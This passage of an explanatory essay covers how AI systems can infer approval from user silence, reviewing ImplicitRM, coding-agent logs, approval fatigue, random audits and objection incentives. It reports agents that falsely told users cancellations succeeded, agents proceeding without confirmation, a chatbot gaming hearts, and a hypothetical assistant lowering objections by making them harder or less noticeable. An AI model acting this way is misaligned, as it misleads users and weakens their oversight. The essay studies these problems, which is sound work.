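Let p be the chance that a user likes a particular reply, and t the chance that she is inclined to copy a reply she likes. If liking and inclination are independent given the text of the reply, she copies it with probability p · t. Users fall into four groups, according to whether they like the reply and whether they are inclined to copy, and only those who meet both conditions copy it. The last column gives the probability that a user belongs to each group if she didn't copy the reply, when p is 0.8 and t is 0.25.

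| Group | Copies? | Probability if she did not copy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it and acts | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Likes it but does not act | No | p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) | 75% |
| Dislikes it but was inclined to act | No | (1 − p)t / (1 − pt) | 6.25% |
| Dislikes it and was not inclined to act | No | (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt) | 18.75% |

Two small neural networks, both built on the same frozen language model, estimate p and t from the text. They train together:

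1. Estimate p and t for a batch of replies.
2. Use them to calculate the four group probabilities for each reply.
3. Treat the total for the two "likes" groups as the label for p. It is 1 for a copied reply and 0.75 for the uncopied one above.
4. Treat the total for the two "acts" groups as the label for t. It is 1 for a copied reply and 0.0625 for the uncopied one.
5. Adjust both networks towards their labels, and repeat with the next batch.

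In the heart-based method, the label in the third step would be 0 instead of 0.75.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective for p is unbiased. If the group probabilities are correct, it equals, on average, the objective they would use if they could see whether every user liked every reply. The example shows why. Users copy the reply 20 per cent of the time, which gives a label of 1, and don't copy it 80 per cent of the time, which gives 0.75. The average label is

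0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

which is the true value of p.

### What the theorem assumes

The condition that the group probabilities are correct is a demanding one, because the method calculates them from p and t, the very quantities it is trying to learn. Suppose that p is really 0.8 but the networks have settled on 0.25, with t at 0.8. They still predict that 20 per cent of users will copy the reply, which matches the data. An uncopied reply now gets a label of 0.0625, and the average label is

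0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25

Training therefore doesn't correct the wrong estimate. The same happens with any p and t whose product equals the copy rate, because the average label is then pt + p(1 − t), which equals p. The networks can't distinguish a popular reply that few people copy from an unpopular reply copied by nearly everyone who likes it. For a similar reason, the gain from objecting couldn't be separated from its cost.

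The model doesn't determine which network estimates preference. If p and t swapped values for every reply, every predicted copy rate would stay the same. Something outside the objective has to determine which network does so, such as the networks' starting values or the language model they are built on. In the main experiments, that language model was already a reward model, so it probably supplied a lot of information about what people like. ImplicitRM also improved on the simplest method when Wang and colleagues built it on ordinary language models.

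### How well it worked

The experiments used three datasets in which every reply already had a rating. Wang and colleagues split the ratings at the median into "liked" and "disliked", hid some of the "liked" labels to imitate missing reactions, and tested how well each method recovered the original labels. In the R² scores below, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Missing reaction counts as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
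|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the best R² on all three datasets, though a competing method called SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. Disabling either of the method's two main parts lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 in one case and 0.65 in the other. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which is which.)

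Wang and colleagues also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots, which they tested on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A chatbot based on Qwen2.5 gave safe responses 84 per cent of the time when its reward model was trained with missing reactions counted as dislikes, 91 per cent with the best competing method and 93 per cent with ImplicitRM.

The method helps most when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than that of counting missing reactions as dislike when 10 per cent of liked replies got a reaction, and 0.10 higher when 90 per cent did. Hearts from Meta's users are far rarer than the reactions in this test. If those users like half of the replies they get, they give hearts to 0.2 per cent of the replies they like.

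The experiments used simulated users, whose silence was simpler than the kind the method is designed for. According to the appendix, whether a simulated user reacts depends only on whether she likes the reply, and the researchers then add or remove reactions at random until the chosen share of liked replies has one. A liked factual answer and a liked joke are therefore equally likely to get a reaction. Since replies that people like more are also more likely to get a reaction, even the simplest method should put replies in the right order and get only the levels wrong. The experiments did not include the difficult case, in which popular replies of one kind get fewer reactions than mediocre replies of another.

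The simulation also makes a user's inclination to act depend on whether she likes the reply, whereas the derivation assumes that the two are independent once the text is known. This mismatch matters less because a user who dislikes a reply never copies it, so her inclination to act doesn't affect the data.

### The same model for objections

ImplicitRM is about missing praise, but the model also works in reverse:

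objected = dislikes × speaks up

Let d be the chance that a user dislikes a response, and s the chance that she says so if she does. If she doesn't object, the probability that she disliked it is

d(1 − s) / (1 − ds)

This is the formula for "likes it but does not act" with the terms renamed, so the same training procedure and theorem apply, under the same condition. Suppose 20 per cent of users object to a response. This could happen if a quarter of users dislike it and four in five of those object, in which case about 6 per cent of the silent users dislike it. It could also happen if four in five users dislike it and only a quarter of those object, in which case 75 per cent of the silent users dislike it.

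Treating dislike as yes or no is a bigger simplification here than it is for copying, because whether someone speaks up depends on how much she minds, which is why the model compares D with c. With the earlier kitchen values (β = 2, c = 2), a person objects 12 per cent of the time if her gain from objecting is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if it is 3. If the two gains are equally common, 88 per cent of the silent dislike is of the milder kind. A model with one value of s per response would give silent dislike the same weight as voiced dislike.

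Wang and colleagues also assume that users copy only what they like, and leave misclicks to future work. If the same assumption were applied to objections, every objection would count as proof of dislike, even one made by pressing the wrong button.

Records that contain both praise and objections slightly narrow the possible range for the share of responses that pleased users. In the Qwen data, engineers praised 3.5 per cent of the responses they replied to and objected to 20.0 per cent. If the labels are right and every response either pleased or displeased the engineer, between 3.5 and 80 per cent of the responses were pleasing. The true share depends on how often engineers praise responses that please them and object to those that don't. All three figures are unknown, and the record has only the two observed rates from which to estimate them.

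Ignoring the silent rounds means assuming that people are as ready to praise a response they approve of as to object to one they dislike. The engineers would then have approved of 3.5 out of every 23.5 responses, or 15 per cent. That is hard to believe, because the labelling model classed fewer than 10 per cent of the conversations as failed or abandoned. If the engineers instead objected to half of what they disliked, they disliked 40 per cent of responses, approved of 60 per cent and praised about 6 per cent of those they approved of. Silence would then be 1.9 times as likely after a response they approved of as after one they disliked.

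The engineers therefore seem to resemble the few dog trainers who punished but rarely rewarded. Most of the volunteer trainers did the opposite, so a learner that applied a rule about silence from one setting to the other would mistake approval for disapproval, or the reverse.

### What developers do when they are not content

Programmers who use coding agents often object to what the agents do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

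That is more than twice the Qwen Team's 20 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and labelling rules, and both had a language model do the labelling. Developers who publish their sessions are also early adopters. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user in the data an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail.

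Users pushed back about ten times as often as they interrupted. We would expect this if users object less when objecting takes more effort, since interrupting requires watching the agent while it works. Another, simpler explanation is that users often had little time to interrupt and nothing to judge until the agent had finished. Half of all turns took less than about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half.

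Users had few other chances to give feedback, because the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Baumann and colleagues note with surprise that it stopped much less often in their data than in Anthropic's own 2026 study of Claude Code (by McCain and colleagues).

Developers can reject an agent's code by deleting it without telling the agent, and a learner that used only the conversation would miss the objection. Only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project, mainly because developers left out about 30 per cent of what the agents wrote. The project's history records the deletion but not the reason. The code may have been bad, or the developer may have changed her plans.

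Developers haven't necessarily checked and approved the code that survives. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed lines, which is known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56 per cent when they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

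Their security figures suggest that scrutiny is at least part of the explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe coding, 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Yet users pushed back in about 46 per cent of turns in all three.

### Faults that nobody noticed

Some of the chatbot users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed had objections that they didn't voice. Others didn't object because they hadn't noticed the fault, which looks the same in a log.

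In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied unnoticed faults by having 36 participants each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants had to pass the tests before handing over the code, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

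Participants handed over the code with the defect unresolved in 43 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident, averaging 4.30 in the first round of tasks, compared with 4.12 for those who hadn't.

These results put a rough limit on how much a learner can infer from acceptance. If people always hand over correct code, and hand over defective code 61 per cent of the time, acceptance is 1.65 times as likely when the code is correct. The ratio is 1.2 for beginners, who resolved only 17 per cent of the hidden defects, and 2.3 for advanced programmers, who resolved 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

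A cost of objecting can't explain these failures. Participants could ask the agent for a correction in a sentence, and they were there to produce working code. In the earlier formula, they are cases where the noticing factor, a, is low, but a single record of silence doesn't show whether a or c is responsible. The two would come apart if circumstances changed:

| | She noticed the fault and let it pass | She did not notice it |
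|---|---|---|
| In the log | No objection | No objection |
| Her opinion of the work | Dislikes it | Thinks it is fine |
| If objecting becomes easier | She objects more often | No change |
| If something reveals the fault | No change | She objects if it is worth the effort |

In the study, participants readily identified faulty code when a failed test and a comment exposed the problem. Their extra vigilance after such a failure may not last. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between.

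A system can observe some signs of attention without asking the user. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent more of that time not typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent on the other tasks), perhaps because they were reading. A learner could give more weight to silence after a long look than after a quick one. But participants presumably spent part of the extra time repairing the defect, so duration would be a weaker guide to whether someone had checked code that turned out to be correct. Heart rate and breathing showed no reliable difference.

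Users also miss mistakes because checking takes effort too. In 12 interviews before the experiment, some people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they deliberately skipped checks when they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much. Others realised only later that they hadn't been paying attention. One participant stopped checking the agent's work once it seemed reliable. As an agent's mistakes become rarer, a user's silence may therefore become weaker evidence about the ones that remain.

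Undetected faults can also end up in the training data. In one of the Qwen Team's labelling examples, an engineer glances at a function with an obvious bug and says it looks fine. The team's instructions are to label this approval positive but flag it as unreasonable, and not to use such cases as positive examples. If she had moved on without a word, the label would have been neutral. Under the instructions, the flag has little importance for neutral messages, and the training method teaches the model to imitate work labelled neutral, so the model would learn to reproduce the bug.

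ImplicitRM would not solve this problem even if its group probabilities were exactly right. It is designed to recover what users liked, and most of the participants who handed over defective code were confident it was good.

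## Asking, auditing and making objection cheaper

A learner that treats a person's silence as weak evidence can ask her what she thinks, but the answer has to be worth the interruption. Suppose a robot has rearranged her kitchen, she has said nothing for one morning, and the robot is deciding whether to arrange the rest of the house the same way. Continuing is worth 10 to her if she likes the style and −10 if she dislikes it. Stopping is worth 0. Asking subtracts 2, and the robot then continues only if she says she likes the style.

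If p is the chance that she likes the style, continuing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, and asking is worth 10p − 2. The robot started at p = 0.5, and the effect of one morning without an objection depends on whether it assumes that objecting costs her 0 or 2.

| | Assumes objecting is free | Models a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 88% | 53% |
| Continue | 7.6 | 0.6 |
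| Ask | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The robot that ignores the cost of objecting continues, while the robot that models it asks. If objecting really costs her 2, continuing leaves her 2.7 worse off on average than asking.

If the robot would otherwise continue, asking changes what it does only if she dislikes the style, and it then saves her 10. Asking is therefore better than continuing when the chance that she dislikes the style is above 20 per cent. By the same reasoning, asking is better than stopping when the chance that she likes it is above 20 per cent. The robot should therefore ask when the chance that she dislikes it is between 20 and 80 per cent.

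*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, proves a general version of this. Its agents can stay silent, ask, assist or act. If the value of each option is a straight-line function of one probability, the best option can change only where two lines cross. An option may also never be best at any probability. If a question cost her more than 5, for example, the robot should never ask, and should continue or stop, whichever looked better.

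The example also assumes that the answer covers only one decision. If it settled two decisions of the same size, asking would save 20 whenever she disliked the style. Even the robot that assumes objecting is free should then ask, because a 12 per cent chance of saving 20 is worth 2.4.

All of these figures depend on her answering truthfully. She might dislike the kitchen but call it lovely because the robot has evidently gone to some trouble. With the cost of objecting modelled, asking remains better than continuing as long as fewer than about 57 per cent of people who dislike the style say they like it. Honest answers can also be uninformed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who handed over defective code were confident that it was correct, so they would probably have sincerely said yes if asked whether they were happy with it.

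### Random audits

An assistant with many users can estimate how much dislike goes unspoken without knowing why people keep quiet. Suppose nobody objected to 1,000 of its actions. It picks 50 of these actions at random, asks the people affected, and finds that they disliked 9. The estimated rate is 18 per cent, or about 180 of the 1,000. The standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or about 5.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 29 per cent.

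The assistant has to choose at random which actions to ask about. If it asked only about actions it was unsure of, the answers would provide little information about the ones where it was confident but wrong.

An audit also helps to separate dislike from reluctance to speak up, which a record of objections alone can't do. Suppose the assistant had received 60 objections over the same period. People would then have disliked about 240 actions and objected to 25 per cent of them. In the Boltzmann model with β at 2, if everyone minded equally, the cost of objecting exceeds the gain by about 0.55.

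Fifty questions are too few to detect rare mistakes. If people had disliked none of the 50 actions, the true rate of disliked actions could still have been nearly 6 per cent. If some of the actions delete files, the assistant should sample those more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate.

Some people won't answer, and a missing answer is as ambiguous as a missing objection. Suppose only 30 of the 50 people reply, and 9 of those disliked the action. The share of all 50 who disliked it could be anything from 18 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply was content, to 58 per cent, if none of them was. People who find complaining a nuisance probably feel the same about answering questions, so counting missing answers as approval would repeat the original mistake. The assistant's maker could instead contact some of the 20 who didn't reply in another way, such as by telephone.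 If it reached 10 of them at random and 4 had disliked the action, the estimate for all 50 would be 34 per cent.

The audit's 50 questions, at a burden of 2 each, impose a total burden of 100. Asking about all 1,000 actions in advance would impose a burden of 2,000 but prevent losses of only 1,800, given the stakes in the illustration and a dislike rate of 18 per cent. Assuming the same burden for every question probably understates the total, since the tenth question in a day is more annoying than the first. In the framework of Tang and colleagues, questions both reduce the value of each decision and count against a total budget.

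Their survey also describes a gap that auditing only actions would leave. An assistant that offers help gets feedback when people reject bad suggestions, but when it stays silent, it gets none about whether they needed help. They call this selective feedback. An audit could cover this gap by also sampling occasions when the assistant did nothing.

### Cheaper objections and undo

The robot's maker could make it easier to object instead of having the robot ask. If objecting took no effort in the kitchen example, the robot would be 88 per cent sure that she likes the style after one morning without an objection, above the 80 per cent it needs to continue without asking.

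This works only if she sees what the robot did. If she notices fewer than three in four changes, one morning without an objection can't take the robot from even odds to 80 per cent, however convenient the button is. The robot can at least direct her attention to the cupboard by asking about it.

An undo button also reduces the harm from a wrong guess. Suppose undoing the new arrangement limits her loss to 3, including the effort of pressing the button. If she always pressed it when she disliked the result, the robot that models the cost would value continuing at 3.9 and asking at 3.3. But undoing is a form of objection, and she may not do it. Continuing is better than asking only if at least 82 per cent of people who dislike the result undo it.

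Undo doesn't help once someone has read a message. Even where undo works, people may not know in advance which actions they can reverse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action is reversible, but they did not test whether this changes people's decisions.

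### Required confirmation and automatic approval

Designers can require an agent to wait for a yes before consequential acts, so that silence from someone who is asleep, busy or unaware of the request doesn't count as permission. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a strict limit on what the agent may do, which no expected benefit can outweigh. Their agent keeps a record of permissions that only explicit, verified consent can change. It may use past behaviour to guess what someone would agree to, but it can't treat that guess as agreement.

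The usual objection to asking for approval is that people who see too many requests start approving them automatically. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users stop paying close attention over time, and that some turn the requests off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

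As a rough estimate from these figures, if people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval favours "safe" by 1.12 to 1. An explicit approval is hardly more informative than silence, since a morning without objections in the kitchen example gives almost the same ratio when the cost of objecting is 2. After 50 requests, the ratio for an approval falls to about 1.02.

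The experiment probably overstates the problem for people working on their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command would not have destroyed anything of theirs. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check.

Other research supports the general finding. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. An assistant that took this choice as consent and a lasting preference would be wrong, because these participants made it out of irritation.

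However, 76.6 per cent of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, asking only about consequential actions might get more careful answers. But the paid testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous, which is a reason for caution.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tests more directly whether fewer requests help. In the study, 113 participants without professional software experience supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

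The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity (95 per cent range 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

Fewer requests therefore didn't make people more careful in this study. This is only weak evidence against fatigue, because 18 requests may be too few to tire people much, and the two groups' interfaces differed in other ways. The figures also imply that people who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The requests in Yan's study described everyday actions in plain language, and participants had practised judging similar examples beforehand.

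The wording of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that didn't explain the effect of a command contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

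One solution is to ask about the plan instead of every step, an approach that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes in existing agents. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because people may reject plans for reasons of taste that don't apply to a single command. But taste is usually what the learner is meant to learn, and a question that people answer "no" 39 per cent of the time reveals far more about it than one they almost always answer "yes".

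Another solution is to have software screen actions and involve the person only when it finds a risk. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. This strongly supports using such screening as a safeguard, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check is designed to catch harmful actions, so an assistant can't learn from it whether someone likes the result of a harmless one.

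### Agents that go ahead without an answer

Asking helps only if the agent waits for the answer. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with simulated users, then tested them by replacing some sentences in a user's reply with "[inaudible]". The simulated user believed that the agent had heard everything.

When the missing sentence was the user's "yes", an untrained agent asked again in 74 per cent of cases and went ahead in 18 per cent. After training with users whose replies always arrived in full, the agent went ahead in 78 per cent.

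The training reward depended only on whether the shop's database was correct at the end. The users in these cases really had agreed, so going ahead produced the right result and asking again earned no extra reward. Such a reward does not teach an agent to distinguish a yes from a missing answer. With real users, the missing answer might have been "no, wait". Real users also leave no marker where an answer should have been, so their silence may be easier to overlook. But the finding comes from one fairly small model and one shopping benchmark, and the paper reports it as a side effect of training, not as its main result.

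Telling an agent to ask more doesn't solve the problem. In a second benchmark, about booking restaurants, hotels and trains, Bao and colleagues added an instruction warning the agent that replies might be incomplete. It then asked about five times as often after a gap, but its success rate hardly changed (up 1.9 points for the untrained agent and down 1.2 for the trained one). They also went back to 150 points where a gap seemed to have removed something the task needed. Restoring the lost reply improved the results by 11 points. Asking once at that point recovered 41 per cent of this gain, whereas asking after every gap recovered only 12 per cent. (The first figure fell to 25 per cent when they excluded cases they had mislabelled.)

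*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), which tests agents that make bookings for a simulated user, also found that instructions to ask have little effect. Some questions are necessary, such as asking for consent before sharing a personal detail that the user wants to control. A simple rule-based program that asked only the necessary questions succeeded every time. One that asked before every step also did, but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. One that never asked succeeded 51 per cent of the time.

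Telling two language models to ask when unsure raised their success rates by 3 and 4 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. Across 17 models, those that asked more unnecessary questions tended to succeed less often, partly because the weakest models kept repeating themselves. When the user's notes showed that she was undecided and wanted the agent to ask before booking, the models asked only 46 per cent of the time.

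The benchmark covers only open-weight models, the best of which succeeded 82 per cent of the time, so better models may need less help choosing their questions. Its simulated user always answers correctly and never gets tired. Even so, many agents skipped questions they had explicit instructions to ask.

### Rewarding a system for few objections

Training the assistant to receive as few objections as possible may not avoid these problems. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of an objection depends only on D − c, so the assistant gains as much by raising c as by lowering D. It can also reduce objections in a way that people are less likely to notice. In the kitchen example with β at 2, suppose she values the old arrangement at 0, an arrangement she dislikes at −1 and one she likes at +1. An objection restores the old arrangement.

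| | She objects | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes it, and objecting is free | 88% | −0.12 |
| She dislikes it, and objecting costs 2 | 12% | −1.12 |
| She dislikes it, objecting is free, but she notices only 13.5% of the time | 12% | −0.88 |
| She likes it, and objecting is free | 12% | +0.88 |

An assistant rewarded for few objections would be indifferent between the last three rows. If objections happen to be rarer when it works at night or makes thirty changes at once, training will favour those habits, even if the assistant doesn't intend to discourage her. The robot in RLIF has the same incentive because it loses a point for each intervention.

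There is some evidence that training on people's reactions can change the reactions without improving the work. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye more often because this earned it hearts. That example involves praise, so it doesn't show that a system will learn to make objecting harder. The agent trained by Bao and colleagues did remove a chance to object by going ahead without a confirmation, but its reward didn't count objections, so it doesn't test the incentive to make objecting harder either. Tang and colleagues warn that using visible acceptance as a reward favours moments when people find it easy to accept, and argue that designers shouldn't automatically maximise acceptance.

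Businesses that lose money when customers leave already have a similar incentive. Liu tested agents on simulated cancellation pages that tried to shame the user into staying, offered discounts or a pause, and added an exit survey. An agent that handles such a page makes objecting easier for its user, and 9 of the 17 models always cancelled successfully. But agents failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those they told the user that they had succeeded. The user would then have no reason to object again until the next bill. Because the pages were scripted, the results show that obstruction can work on some agents, but they don't show that a trained assistant would invent it.

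A developer could try to remove the incentive by adding the cost back. The estimate of D would be the log odds of an objection divided by β, plus c. If the assistant raised c by 2, the first term would fall by 2 and the second would rise by 2, so the estimate would stay the same and the assistant would gain nothing. This works only if the developer measures the new cost. If the developer used last year's figure for c, the assistant would still benefit from making the complaint form longer.

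Basing the assistant's reward on random audits avoids the need to measure c, because people no longer have to start the complaint themselves. The assistant shouldn't choose which actions to audit or write the questions, since it could then leave out its worst work or ask leading questions. Someone also has to follow up with people who don't reply. Otherwise, the assistant could improve its score by annoying its critics until they stop answering.
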